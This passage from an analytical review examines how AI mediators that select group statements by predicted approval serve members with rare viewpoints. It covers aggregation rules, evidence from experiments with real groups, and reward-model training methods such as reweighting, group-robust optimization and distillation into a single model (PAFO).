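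A veto would help an outnumbered member whose preferences the model predicts well. If the member holds a rare viewpoint, however, the mediator might use their veto on the wrong drafts. If it predicts a rank of fifth out of 16 for a draft that the member finds offensive, the member cannot block that draft, and the simulated election will still appear to satisfy the guarantee.

### Why changing the rule made no clear difference

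Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule mattered to real groups. They selected statements using the mean, the product and the minimum, asked participants to rate them, and calculated the groups' welfare from the ratings under each of the three formulas. If the rules had worked as intended, each rule's statements would have scored best on its own formula. None showed this advantage, and neither the average rating nor the lowest rating differed reliably between rules.

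Only one of the nine comparisons (three pairs of rules times three formulas) had a confidence interval that excluded chance. It showed the opposite of the expected result, with statements selected by the mean doing better for the least satisfied member than statements selected by the minimum. If the comparisons were independent and the rules made no difference, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded chance.

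Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the mean already helps the least satisfied member, so the other rules add little. Their main experiments support this, since selecting by the mean also raised the lowest ratings compared with the same generator without selection.

This overlap is more likely because the groups are small. Suppose that members' approvals are independent and follow bell curves with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across drafts. The correlation between a draft's mean approval and its lowest approval is then 0.67 in a group of five, but only 0.23 in a group of 100. With perfect predictions and 16 drafts, the least satisfied member of a group of five would have an expected approval of −0.37 under the mean rule and −0.06 under the minimum rule. A small experiment could miss this modest gain.

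The choice of aggregation rule would matter even less if the candidates were similar. If the 16 drafts are mostly rewordings of two or three positions, the rules will often select the same position, and sometimes the same draft. Even when they select different drafts, participants may hardly notice the difference.

Prediction error could cancel the gain. Suppose that predicted and true approvals have a correlation of 0.5 for every member, so the model gets two thirds of pairwise choices right. In the same group of five, both rules then leave the least satisfied member at about −0.77. If predictions are even less accurate, the mean does slightly better for that member, because errors partly cancel in an average, while the minimum depends on a single score that may be the lowest only by mistake. A fairly inaccurate reward model could therefore have produced the one result that went the wrong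 way, though it may also be chance.

These explanations are compatible, and data from the experiment could help separate them. If the rules usually selected the same draft, overlap would be the main reason for the null result. If they usually selected different drafts, but the member with the lowest predicted score was often not the one with the lowest real rating, prediction error would be the more likely cause. Changing the rule made no detectable difference with this reward model, generator and group size, but until someone makes this comparison, that is weak evidence that the rule is unimportant in general.

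### Rules that allow for uncertain predictions

A mediator could also use a range of possible scores for each member instead of a single best guess. In expected-utility aggregation, it calculates the group's welfare for each possible set of scores and averages the results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that in the first example the model gives a probability of *p* that the fifth member would rate A at 2, and otherwise predicts 5.5. The expected minimum for A is then

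$$5.5\,(1-p) + 2p = 5.5 - 3.5p$$

This falls below B's 5 when *p* is above about 14% (one in seven). The product rule, with its welfare averaged in the same way, selects B only when *p* is above 83%, and the mean always selects A. Uncertainty therefore has the greatest effect when the rule gives priority to the worst-off member.

This protection works only if the model assigns enough probability to the unusual reaction. If only 5% of people who write the same paragraph as the fifth member would dislike A, a perfectly calibrated model sets *p* to 5%, and A still has the higher expected minimum.

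"Robust aggregation" can refer to two different approaches. One guards against the worst plausible case by choosing the statement whose largest possible shortfall against the alternatives is smallest. Under the minimum rule, A could be 3 points worse than B, while B could be only 0.5 points worse than A, so the mediator selects B however small *p* is. The drawback is that when the model knows very little about someone, a rating of 2 may be plausible for that person on every draft. The worst case is then the same for all drafts, and the mediator has no reason to prefer one.

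The other approach limits the influence of outliers, for example by using the median. This stops one badly wrong prediction from deciding the outcome, but it also limits the influence of an accurate prediction for a lone dissenter. A's median is 6 whether the fifth member's score is 5.5 or 2, so A wins either way. An organizer who wants to protect rare viewpoints should check which kind of robustness a method offers.

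### Predicted ballots in newer systems

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which a "jury" of personalized reward models votes on an AI system's possible responses. Freedman tested it with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, each defined by the weights they gave to six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity. The system estimated these weights from each person's choices between responses. Its predictions for new pairs of responses matched the simulated people's true preferences 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st.

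The method avoids one cause of majority bias by estimating each juror's weights separately, with a penalty on large weights that pulls them toward zero instead of the population average. Since a ballot depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, shrinking them all proportionally does not change a vote. However, the reward models were given the same six concerns that defined the simulated people, so the test does not measure how well the method works for someone who cares about something else. The agreement figures are also averages over each century, which could hide worse predictions for smaller groups such as the reformists, who made up a quarter of the simulated 16th-century population.

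The voting rule did matter in this system. Freedman compared four rules on three questions. Juries drawn from a single century usually chose the same response under all four, but juries that mixed the centuries did so on only one question. On gender equality, two rules that give special weight to first choices most often elected the 16th-century juries' favorite, while the Borda count and a rule based on pairwise victories most often elected the 20th-century juries' favorite. Freedman had deliberately created jurors with different values and responses with different moral outlooks. The difference between the rules fits the idea that similar participants and similar drafts contributed to Bakker and colleagues' null result, although the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

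Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply the minimum rule while the statement is being written. They simulate each participant by giving that person's opinion to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and treat the probability it assigns to a text as the person's approval. The search extends several partial statements at a time and keeps the four with the highest approval from their least satisfied simulated participant.

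The measure is egalitarian perplexity, the perplexity for the participant whose simulation assigns the text the lowest probability. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so lower is better. The search averaged 2.87 on three discussions from the Habermas Machine's data. Choosing the best of four complete drafts gave 6.35, and the Habermas Machine's own statements scored 15.69.

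These numbers show that the search was good at finding text its simulated participants were likely to write, but not that real participants would prefer it, because the same kind of prompted model guided the search and scored the result. If the simulation gets someone's preference wrong, the search optimizes for the wrong preference and the evaluation then gives the result a high score. In the first example, an evaluator using the predicted scores would report that nobody rates A below 5.5. The comparison may also favor text written by Llama. Blair and Larson suggest that the Habermas Machine may have scored poorly because its statements came from a different model.

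A separate test compared the simulated approvals with real ratings from 42 people, who had written opinions on abortion and rated five statements each. The correlation rose when the model received more of each person's opinion, but the paper describes it as "still somewhat low" even with the full text. A second simulation would be an imperfect substitute for such ratings, because two models can share mistaken assumptions about a rare viewpoint.

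Comparing simulated groups with real ones can reveal errors that are not visible in the simulation alone. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, starting each simulated member from a real participant's initial answer. In two analyses designed to make the comparison fairer, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human ones. The task had a correct answer and involved no group statement, so the gap may differ in size for a mediator. But the simulated groups agreed too much, and the same error in a mediator would hide dissent.

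## What tests with real groups have found

Participants in experiments with AI mediators generally approved of the statements they were shown, and on average even the least satisfied member of a group was more satisfied with a selected statement than with the alternatives. This is the best evidence that selecting statements by predicted approval doesn't routinely sacrifice a group member, but it is much weaker evidence about rare viewpoints because the experiments did not examine them separately.

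### The least satisfied member

In the main evaluation by Bakker and colleagues, 530 people in groups of five rated statements from four sources. Two were versions of Chinchilla that had only received a prompt, one was the fine-tuned generator without selection, and one was the full system, which kept whichever of 16 drafts had the highest mean predicted approval. The team compared the sources by each group's mean rating and by its lowest rating. On both measures, the full system beat each of the others more often than it lost. It did so again with 267 people in groups of four, who discussed topics absent from the training data.

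Selection accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. If a participant had a 50% chance of rating an unselected draft from the fine-tuned generator at or above some level, such as "agree", the team's regression implies that selection raised that chance to about 53%, or 56% on the unfamiliar topics. A similar calculation for fine-tuning the generator gives 60%, or 59% on the unfamiliar topics. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay by members of the same team, reports that in the Habermas Machine the simulated election contributed most to the high ratings. Selection could not have improved the ratings in either system if the reward model's predictions were no better than chance, so the predictions must be useful for most people.

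A higher minimum does not mean that the least satisfied member accepts the statement. In the group that discussed banning smoking in the home, participant 3 wanted a complete ban and the others opposed one. The members gave these ratings, where 4 is neutral:

| Statement | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system: ban smoking in public places, but not in the home | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 |
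| Generator without selection: ban it in homes with children | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Prompted model: ban it in the home | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |

The full system's lowest rating was a 3, compared with a 2 for each of the other two, but participant 3 disagreed with its statement. Participant 3 also rated the partial ban below a statement that rejected any ban in the home. Few people who read that participant's paragraph would have predicted this order, although one person's ratings may be partly noise. The mention of public places may have helped.

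### Divisive rounds

Before writing their opinions, group members rated how much they agreed with a one-sentence position on the question. Bakker and colleagues called a round divisive if at least one member agreed and at least one disagreed. About half of the rounds with five-person groups were divisive. On 40.8% of divisive rounds (95% confidence interval 35.4% to 46.2%), every member rated a statement from the full system "somewhat agree" or higher. For the three alternatives, this happened on 32% to 34% of rounds.

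In the other 59% of divisive rounds, the system failed to win everyone's approval. Some failures are unavoidable because people in a group can want incompatible things. Participants rated two statements from each source, and either one could achieve unanimity, so a mediator that presents only one statement would presumably succeed less often.

Unanimity is a weak test of predictions for rare viewpoints because few groups include anyone who holds one. One unhappy member is enough to break unanimity, but if 1% of people hold rare viewpoints, just under 5% of five-person groups include one of them. If the system reached unanimity on 42.9% of divisive rounds without such a person and never on rounds with one, the overall rate would be 40.8%, about two percentage points lower than if rarity made no difference. The confidence interval extends more than five points either way, so the experiment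 could not have detected even this complete failure.

### Leaving opinions out

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the mediator could earn good ratings merely with sensible statements that would please almost any group. They generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the participants, and had all five members rate them. Median agreement was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale among people whose opinions the system had left out (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their ratings of writing quality were only 0.10 points lower, which could be chance. Participants evidently noticed whether a statement reflected their position, even when they thought it equally well written.

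The exclusion test shows that the system responds to what participants write, but not that it predicts everyone's approval equally well. The average increase of 0.47 points would be the same if including a participant's opinion raised that person's agreement by 0.50 points in 95% of cases and lowered it by 0.10 points in the other 5%.

Splitting the result by viewpoint would help, but it would need careful interpretation. A person with a common opinion loses little by being left out, because another member has probably written something similar. If the mediator served everyone equally well, leaving out a person with a rare opinion should therefore do more damage. Equal gaps could be a sign that the mediator made poor use of the rare opinion when it was included.

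The test also can't separate the generator's effect from the reward model's. Leaving an opinion out of the generator's prompt could produce the whole difference, because drafts would no longer mention that person's concerns. A variation would isolate the effect of the predictions by giving the generator all five opinions but leaving one person's predicted approval out of the group score. If people with rare viewpoints gained nothing from having their predicted approval counted, the reward model would probably be at fault.

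Bakker and colleagues say they do not know exactly why even the average participant preferred the selected statements. The full system also received more ratings of "excellent quality", so people may have preferred its statements because they were better written. Or people may have given statements high quality ratings because they agreed with them. The researchers warn that in this second case, more confident or authoritative participants could gain more influence over the result.

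### Majority and minority influence in the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a modest majority of participants, more than 56%, preferred the machine's statements. Human mediators can also misjudge unusual opinions, so the comparison does not measure how accurately either kind of mediator understood people. The overall figure could also hide a small group's dislike of the machine. If everyone in a group making up 5% of participants preferred the human mediator's statements, the overall figure would still be 56% as long as 59% of the other participants preferred the machine's.

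The study's analysis of embeddings is more relevant to minorities. An embedding of a text is a vector, and texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The researchers used embeddings to estimate how much the majority's and the minority's opinions had influenced each group statement. In a simplified version of such an analysis, with **a** as the average vector of the majority's opinions, **b** as that of the minority's and **s** as the vector of the statement, one looks for the weight *w* that gives the best fit to

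$$\mathbf{s} \approx w\,\mathbf{a} + (1-w)\,\mathbf{b}$$

In a group divided four to one, proportional influence would mean a *w* of 0.8. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the first statements weighted the two sides roughly in proportion to their size. After members wrote critiques, the revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight. This is likely because dissatisfied members ask for changes, while satisfied ones have little to add.

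This is good evidence that the machine doesn't ignore the smaller side. But people can influence a statement without approving of it. The speed-limit statement, for example, kept one participant's arguments but rejected that participant's position. An embedding reflects the subject of a text as well as its position, so this kind of analysis might count those borrowed arguments as influence. The essay calls the measure imperfect for a different reason, which is that common ground often involves new ideas that no combination of the original opinions contains.

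The analysis also groups people by which side they take, so it cannot detect a rare reason for taking that side. For example, a statement could give opponents of a smoking ban weight in proportion to their numbers but still describe the tobacco rite some of them practice as a bad habit.

The finding about revised statements, like the other results, reflects the whole process, including human corrections, rather than the reward model alone. The participants' votes in both rounds may have removed statements that the model had wrongly expected them to like. A mediator that relied on predictions throughout might do worse.

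Taking part also changed opinions. Groups were less divided afterwards, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, reports that support tended to rise more for majority positions than for minority ones. A minority view may therefore gain extra weight in the text and still lose ground to the majority in the group. The mediator may not have caused this, since Tessler and colleagues found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in belief. But the shift makes final ratings harder to use as a test of the predictions, because a dissenter who has moved towards the majority may approve of a statement that misrepresents the opinion they first wrote.

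### Who took part

The Habermas Machine experiments had 5,734 participants in the UK, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the team trained the system on a convenience sample of 2,110 people from a crowdsourcing site, which underrepresented people over 65. The team then repeated its tests with a separate, demographically representative sample of about 200 people. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* is therefore wrong to describe all 5,734 participants as a representative sample.

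The machine performed equally well in that sample, which suggests that the uneven ages in the training data did little harm on average. But a sample that matches the population on characteristics such as age will still include few people with rare viewpoints. Among 200 people, we would expect two to hold a view shared by 1% of the population, and their ratings would hardly affect the average. The essay calls for targeted evaluations of different subgroups to confirm the result.

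Bakker and colleagues also applied their consistency filter to the evaluation, keeping 1,164 of 1,687 participants. As with the training data, this may have removed some dissenters. If the unanimity figures include only the people who passed, some rounds may look unanimous because the dissenter's ratings are missing. The team could check this by recalculating the results with everyone included.

The evidence is also limited because screening had removed some provocative questions and groups in both research programs had at most five members. People who distrust AI might not join these groups. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. Skeptics who don't take part give no ratings, so if their other opinions are also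 unusual, those opinions become rarer in the data.

### Later studies of minority opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides the closest later evidence on rare opinions. It tested 18 language models as summarizers, without predicting people's approval or choosing between drafts. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and measured how well the summaries represented minority opinions.

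The researchers defined a minority in two ways. First, they asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Second, they used an algorithm that looks for isolated opinions by comparing the density of embeddings around each opinion with the density around its 20 nearest neighbors. On tariffs, they applied the algorithm separately to people with positive, negative and neutral views and counted the most isolated tenth of each group as a minority. This method finds people with unusual reasons for their view, whom the Habermas Machine's analysis could miss. For example, one such participant favored tariffs because they restart conversations about race.

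On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented both kinds of minority less well. For people who considered themselves a minority, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the isolated opinions, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size as the isolated ones showed gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the pattern. On the five-point ratings behind the scale, a gap of 0.08 is about 0.64 points and a gap of 0.03 is about 0.24. These differences are noticeable but much smaller than the accuracy gaps in Zhao and colleagues' simulations, which measured something else.

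The scores for these summaries came from a model trained on other people's ratings, not from the participants. The model reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how that person would rate the summary. It works much like a personalized reward model, so it could make the same mistakes about rare opinions. If it pulls the predicted ratings of people with rare opinions towards the average, the real gaps are larger than the reported ones. If it gives low scores to unfamiliar wording, the real gaps may be smaller. On held-out data, its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, which is well above the next best model's 0.20 but far from perfect.

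The two definitions also picked out mostly different people, and only about 9% of those who met at least one met both. Some of the self-identified minority had written ordinary opinions, such as that they were unsure and wanted more data. The algorithm can also miss a rare view that a group of people share. If 30 people, or 3% of the sample, held the same rare view and wrote similar paragraphs, each would have 20 close neighbors among the others, so the algorithm could count their view as typical.

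Other recent trials show why researchers should ask dissenters directly. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups of senior members and dissenting juniors. In one condition the AI offered its own counterarguments, and in another it relayed the juniors' dissent anonymously. The relay was meant to help the juniors, but they reported less influence and less support from teammates. Their mean satisfaction with the outcome was 3.25, compared with 5.08 when the AI made its own arguments, while the seniors' ratings stayed fairly steady. The result shows that passing on people's objections does not guarantee that they feel represented, although these juniors were outnumbered and had less power, and nothing suggests that their opinions were rare.

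Averages over whole groups can easily miss differences between outnumbered members and the rest. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money between charities. The mean rating for feeling heard was 4.5 without an AI facilitator and 4.4 with either of two facilitation strategies. The means could be this close even if facilitation made outnumbered members feel less heard and the others slightly more.

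Some critics doubt that approval is the right measure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reach their own conclusions through discussion. On this view, even a mediator with perfect predictions could end a disagreement too early. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) likewise calls for evaluating the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction. These objections apply to common and rare viewpoints alike. Prediction errors are a further, more basic problem, because a mediator that makes them fails even if approval is the right measure.

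### A direct test

The missing experiment would compare predicted and real approval for the same people and drafts, broken down by how rare each person's opinion is. Each member would write an opinion and then rate all 16 drafts, before any voting or critiques could correct the predictor. This workload should be manageable, since participants in the main evaluation by Bakker and colleagues also gave 16 ratings per question, rating eight statements twice.

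The researchers would first convert the model's scores to the rating scale, using separate data. For member *i* and draft *j*, the error *e_ij* is then the predicted rating minus the real one. Let *R_i* measure how rare the member's opinion is in the training data, and let *M_i* be 1 if the member is outnumbered in the group and 0 otherwise. A simple regression would be

$$e_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R_i + \beta_2 M_i + \beta_3 R_i M_i + \text{noise}$$

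fitted once to the winning drafts and once to drafts picked at random. A positive *β*₁ for the winners would mean that the model overestimates the approval of people with rare opinions even when they are in the majority. A positive *β*₃ would mean that the overestimate grows with rarity faster among outnumbered members. If the overestimate appeared only for the winners, selection would be responsible for it. The researchers could also check whether the errors rise with the other members' real ratings, as they would if the model were pulling its predictions towards the rest of the group.

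Overestimating approval does no harm if the same draft would have won anyway, so real approval has to be compared separately. With ratings of all 16 drafts, the researchers could apply the aggregation rule to the real ratings to find which draft should have won. They could then calculate how much approval each member lost because the mediator relied on predictions, and whether members with rare opinions lost more.

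It is difficult to find enough people with rare opinions. Suppose their ratings of the winning drafts have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference from everyone else. They would need about 90 people with rare opinions. If 1% of the population holds such opinions, they would have to recruit about 9,000 people at random, more than took part in all the Habermas Machine experiments combined.

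Starting with existing data would be easier. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that Tessler and colleagues have published their questions and the data they collected. Researchers could estimate how rare each opinion is by comparing it with the others on the same question, then check whether people with rarer opinions gave the winning statements lower ratings. To also measure the prediction errors, they would need scores from the original reward model or from one retrained on the same data.

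## Training the model to serve rare viewpoints better

Developers can try to correct these errors before any group meets by changing whose choices the reward model learns from or how it learns. The smallest change is to recruit different raters, and the largest is to train several models and merge them into one.

### Recruiting more people with rare views

If a sample matches the population, enlarging it gives the model more evidence about every viewpoint but leaves each viewpoint's share of the data unchanged. If 2% of people hold a view, about 21 of the 1,028 raters that Bakker and colleagues retained would hold it, and they would supply about 210 of the 10,434 training pairs. Recruiting ten times as many people at random would raise that to about 2,100 pairs. Predictions for the view would become less noisy, but its holders would still account for 2% of the training loss, so training could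 stop before the model fitted them well.

Changing the share requires oversampling, or recruiting more holders of the view than a random sample would contain. Recruiting another 91 would bring the share to about 10%. In the earlier example of drafts A and B, telling the two types of people apart would then lower the average loss by 0.33 instead of 0.10. But recruiters would have to screen about 4,500 people to find those 91, and they would have to know which view to look for.

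In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how much each group's share of the training data can affect accuracy. They had GPT-4 play users from two groups with different preferences and trained a reward model that got no information about the user. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, the model correctly predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's. With equal numbers, it predicted 67% and 70%. Balancing the data closed the gap, but a model that can't distinguish the groups still can't be very accurate for both.

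Oversampling also distorts the predicted probabilities. Suppose 2% of the people who write a certain paragraph would reject a draft, but these people make up 10% of such writers in the training data. The model will predict a 10% chance of rejection for everyone who writes that paragraph. A developer who knows the sampling rates can correct this afterwards, but the correction returns the prediction to 2%, which doesn't help the people who would reject the draft.

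Designers may get more from a fixed budget by paying for human labels only where they add most. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) trains on AI-generated preference labels for most comparisons and collects human labels for preferences that the AI captures poorly or that the designers consider more important. An optional step uses the human labels to correct bias in the AI-generated ones. To spend the budget well, the designers first need some idea of whose preferences the AI gets wrong.

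### Giving rare examples more weight

Instead of finding new people, a developer can make the existing ones count for more. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight *w* that depends on the person's group *g*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} w_{g(i)}\,\ell_i$$

Giving a group's pairs a weight of 3 has much the same effect as including each pair three times. A view held by 2% of raters would need a weight of 49 to count as much as everyone else's views combined. Any answer those raters gave by mistake would also count 49 times. By a standard approximation, an average over 10,434 pairs weighted this way is about as precise as an average over 820 equally weighted pairs, because 210 of the pairs carry half the total weight.

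If the model gets no information about the person, reweighting can only move the error from one group to another. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the parameters of such a model differ from the ones that would suit group *u* by at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where *η_u* is the group's share of the data, *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are and *D* is a limit on the size of the text features. Reweighting in effect raises *η_u*, but the shares add up to one, so another group's share has to fall. A personalized model can escape this trade-off because it can give the groups different scores.

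Zhao and colleagues tested reweighting on P-RLHF, the personalized model with an embedding for each user. They tried minority weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which raise a 15% group's share of the total weight to at most 19%. Even so, minority accuracy rose by three percentage points on both datasets. Majority accuracy rose slightly on Personal-LLM and fell by two points on DSP. Among the settings that improved fairness, they reported the one with the best majority accuracy, so a heavier weight might have helped the minority more, probably with lower accuracy for the majority.

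Zhao and colleagues also tested regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss when the model treats users unequally. They penalized differences between users' reward distributions rather than differences in accuracy, because accuracy jumps when a prediction changes from wrong to right and so gives training no gradient. This raised minority accuracy by one point on Personal-LLM and lowered it by half a point on DSP. Another weakness is that a model can reduce a penalty on inequality by performing worse for the majority.

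### Training for the worst-off group

Reweighting requires someone to choose the weights. Group-robust training adjusts them automatically by minimizing the loss of whichever group currently has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{a} \sum_g a_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and the weights *a_g* are at least zero and add up to one. The two expressions are equal because the maximum over *a* is reached when all the weight is on the worst group.

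The best-known version for language models is in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024). At each step, the algorithm draws a pair from one group and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss on the pair. It then rescales all the weights to add up to one and updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. It divides by the group's size throughout, so a small group isn't at a disadvantage just because it is drawn less often. If one group's loss stays at 0.9 and another's at 0.3, then with a step size of 0.1 the first group's weight becomes about 3.3 times the second's after 20 steps.

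In simulations with two groups, weighting by inverse group size worked fairly well when the groups differed only in size, but had no effect when they were equally large and one was harder to learn. Group-robust training helped in both cases. Ramesh and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Group-robust training improved accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. The second and fifth groups had the worst results at the start. If the numbering follows the paper's list, these were Egypt and Japan, and since Japan had the most data, the worst-off groups are not always the rarest.

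When a group's answers are partly random, its loss stays high however well the model fits them, so the algorithm keeps adding weight to that group even though the extra weight can't help. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances worst-case and average performance. Their model also takes the person's group as part of the prompt, so it needs the group label during use as well as training.

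Chakraborty and colleagues apply the same idea to people's satisfaction instead of the prediction error. They train one reward model *r_u* for each cluster of users and then train the generator *π* to maximize

$$\min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the cluster with the lowest predicted satisfaction and updates the generator to raise it. When 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, ordinary training produced long positive reviews, while this method produced short positive ones.

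In a larger test, GPT-4 judged how often each trained generator beat the original language model by the standards of two groups. The max-min generator won 57.5% and 60% of comparisons. A generator trained with a single reward model on data split ten to one won 55% for the larger group and 45% for the smaller one. But the max-min generator seems to have been trained on evenly split data, and the single-reward generator won 56% and 52% when its data was also evenly split. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from the balance of the data. The test also used only 50 prompts.

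A max-min generator relies on the reward model for the smallest group, which has the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that results for the minority worsened as its share shrank, and that the method came close to parity only when that share reached about 20%. It proposes learning one representation for all the groups, so that the small group benefits from the large one's data. That should reduce noise, but the features would still come mostly from the majority's choices.

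*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses a different problem, that some groups are harder to please. It compares each reward with past rewards from the same preference group. Suppose rewards average 0.8 for one group and 0.3 for another. A draft with a reward of 0.4 from the second group then counts as a success, although ordinary training might treat it as a failure. This gives the generator a fairer signal, but it can't correct a reward model that ranks the second group's drafts in the wrong order.

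### One model per person

A separate reward model for every participant would remove the majority's influence from training. This worked for the one minority user that Dong and colleagues studied, but it used far more data than a mediator could collect. They report about 100,000 pairs per user in their discussion, though the dataset's total size implies about 40,000. In Bakker and colleagues' format, six ratings on a question yield up to 15 pairs, so one person would have to give ratings on nearly 2,700 questions to produce even 40,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues' general reward models stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and one person would need more than 130 questions to supply that many.

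Dong and colleagues also looked for ways to serve new users with less data. GPO, which learns from many users how to interpret a few examples from a new one, came close on average to the individual models with 30 to 300 pairs, but both they and Zhao and colleagues found that it serves users with rare preferences badly. Borrowing the model of the most similar existing user did only slightly better than no personalization, and it helps even less when nobody in the data resembles the new user. These methods save data by relying on other people, so they help people with rare viewpoints least.

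Fine-tuning a general reward model on one person's preferences also lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests. The drop was as much as 20% when the preferences came from the two simulated datasets, but there was hardly any when they came from human choices between summaries. Weaker reasoning might be a problem for a mediator, which has to work out what a new compromise would mean for someone who never mentioned it.

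### Distilling specialists into one model

Pareto fairness optimization (PAFO), Zhao and colleagues' own method, trains a specialist for each group instead of each person and then combines the specialists. The aim is a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one group better off and none worse off. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train P-RLHF on everyone's pairs, with the user's embedding and a few of their past choices in the input. The result leans towards common preferences, so it serves as the majority's specialist.
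2. Copy this model and continue training the copy on the minority's pairs alone, which gives a minority specialist.
3. For every training pair, take the specialist for that user's group and record its margin, the score of the text the user chose minus the score of the other text.
4. Start a new model, the student, from the minority specialist and train it on everyone's pairs to match the recorded margins as well as the users' choices.

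The fourth step is called distillation, because it transfers what the specialists have learned into a single model. The logistic function turns each specialist's margin into a probability *q_i* and the student's margin into *p_i*, and the student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{choices}} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \big[q_i \log p_i + (1-q_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In the second, the gradient with respect to the student's margin is proportional to *p_i* − *q_i*. If the specialist assigns a choice 80% probability and the student assigns it 30%, this gradient is ten times as large as it would be if the student assigned 75%. Groups for which the student's predictions are further from the specialist's therefore get larger updates, without anyone setting group weights. After training, the developer discards the specialists.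 The student takes only the user's embedding and history, so it doesn't need a group label when deployed.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these updates approximate the ideal direction for a Pareto improvement. The proof assumes that a specialist always gives the user's actual choice at least as high a probability as the student. That need not hold for every pair, since even the minority specialist got 13% of the minority's test pairs wrong on Personal-LLM.

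The table gives accuracy in percent for PAFO and the methods it competes with.

| Method | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Regularization | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

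The paper emphasizes the comparison with an ordinary reward model, which PAFO beat by 18 points for the Personal-LLM minority and 43 for the DSP minority. Most of that gain comes from the user embeddings, which P-RLHF, PAFO's backbone, already has. PAFO's gain over P-RLHF is just under five points on each dataset, and its gain over reweighting, a much simpler method, is 1.7 points. On Personal-LLM, these gains amount to 14 and 5 of the minority's 300 test pairs, so either could be chance. The DSP minority's accuracies are consistent with a test set of 1,500 pairs, which makes the gain over P-RLHF more convincing there. PAFO's clearest advantage over reweighting is that it did not lower majority accuracy on DSP.

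The last step is necessary because the minority specialist alone is less accurate for the majority. On Personal-LLM, its accuracy reached 86.7% for the minority but fell to 74.5% for the majority. On DSP, its accuracy for the majority fell to chance. PAFO kept the majority's accuracy but only 29% of the specialist's gain for the minority on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP.

Zhao and colleagues ran other ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. When they distilled only the majority's specialist into the student, minority accuracy stayed within about a point of P-RLHF's. When they replaced the margins with further ordinary fine-tuning, the student reached 73.7% for the minority on Personal-LLM but only 67.4% on DSP. Minority accuracy rose and then fell as *α* increased, while majority accuracy hardly changed.

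A mediator couldn't use PAFO unchanged, because someone new to a discussion has no embedding. A developer could train the student to read a written opinion instead. The student would then learn from the specialist how people who mention a tobacco rite react to a draft about bad habits. But for people who leave the rite out of their opinion, distillation would teach the student a mixture of the two specialists' answers.

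### Who belongs to the minority

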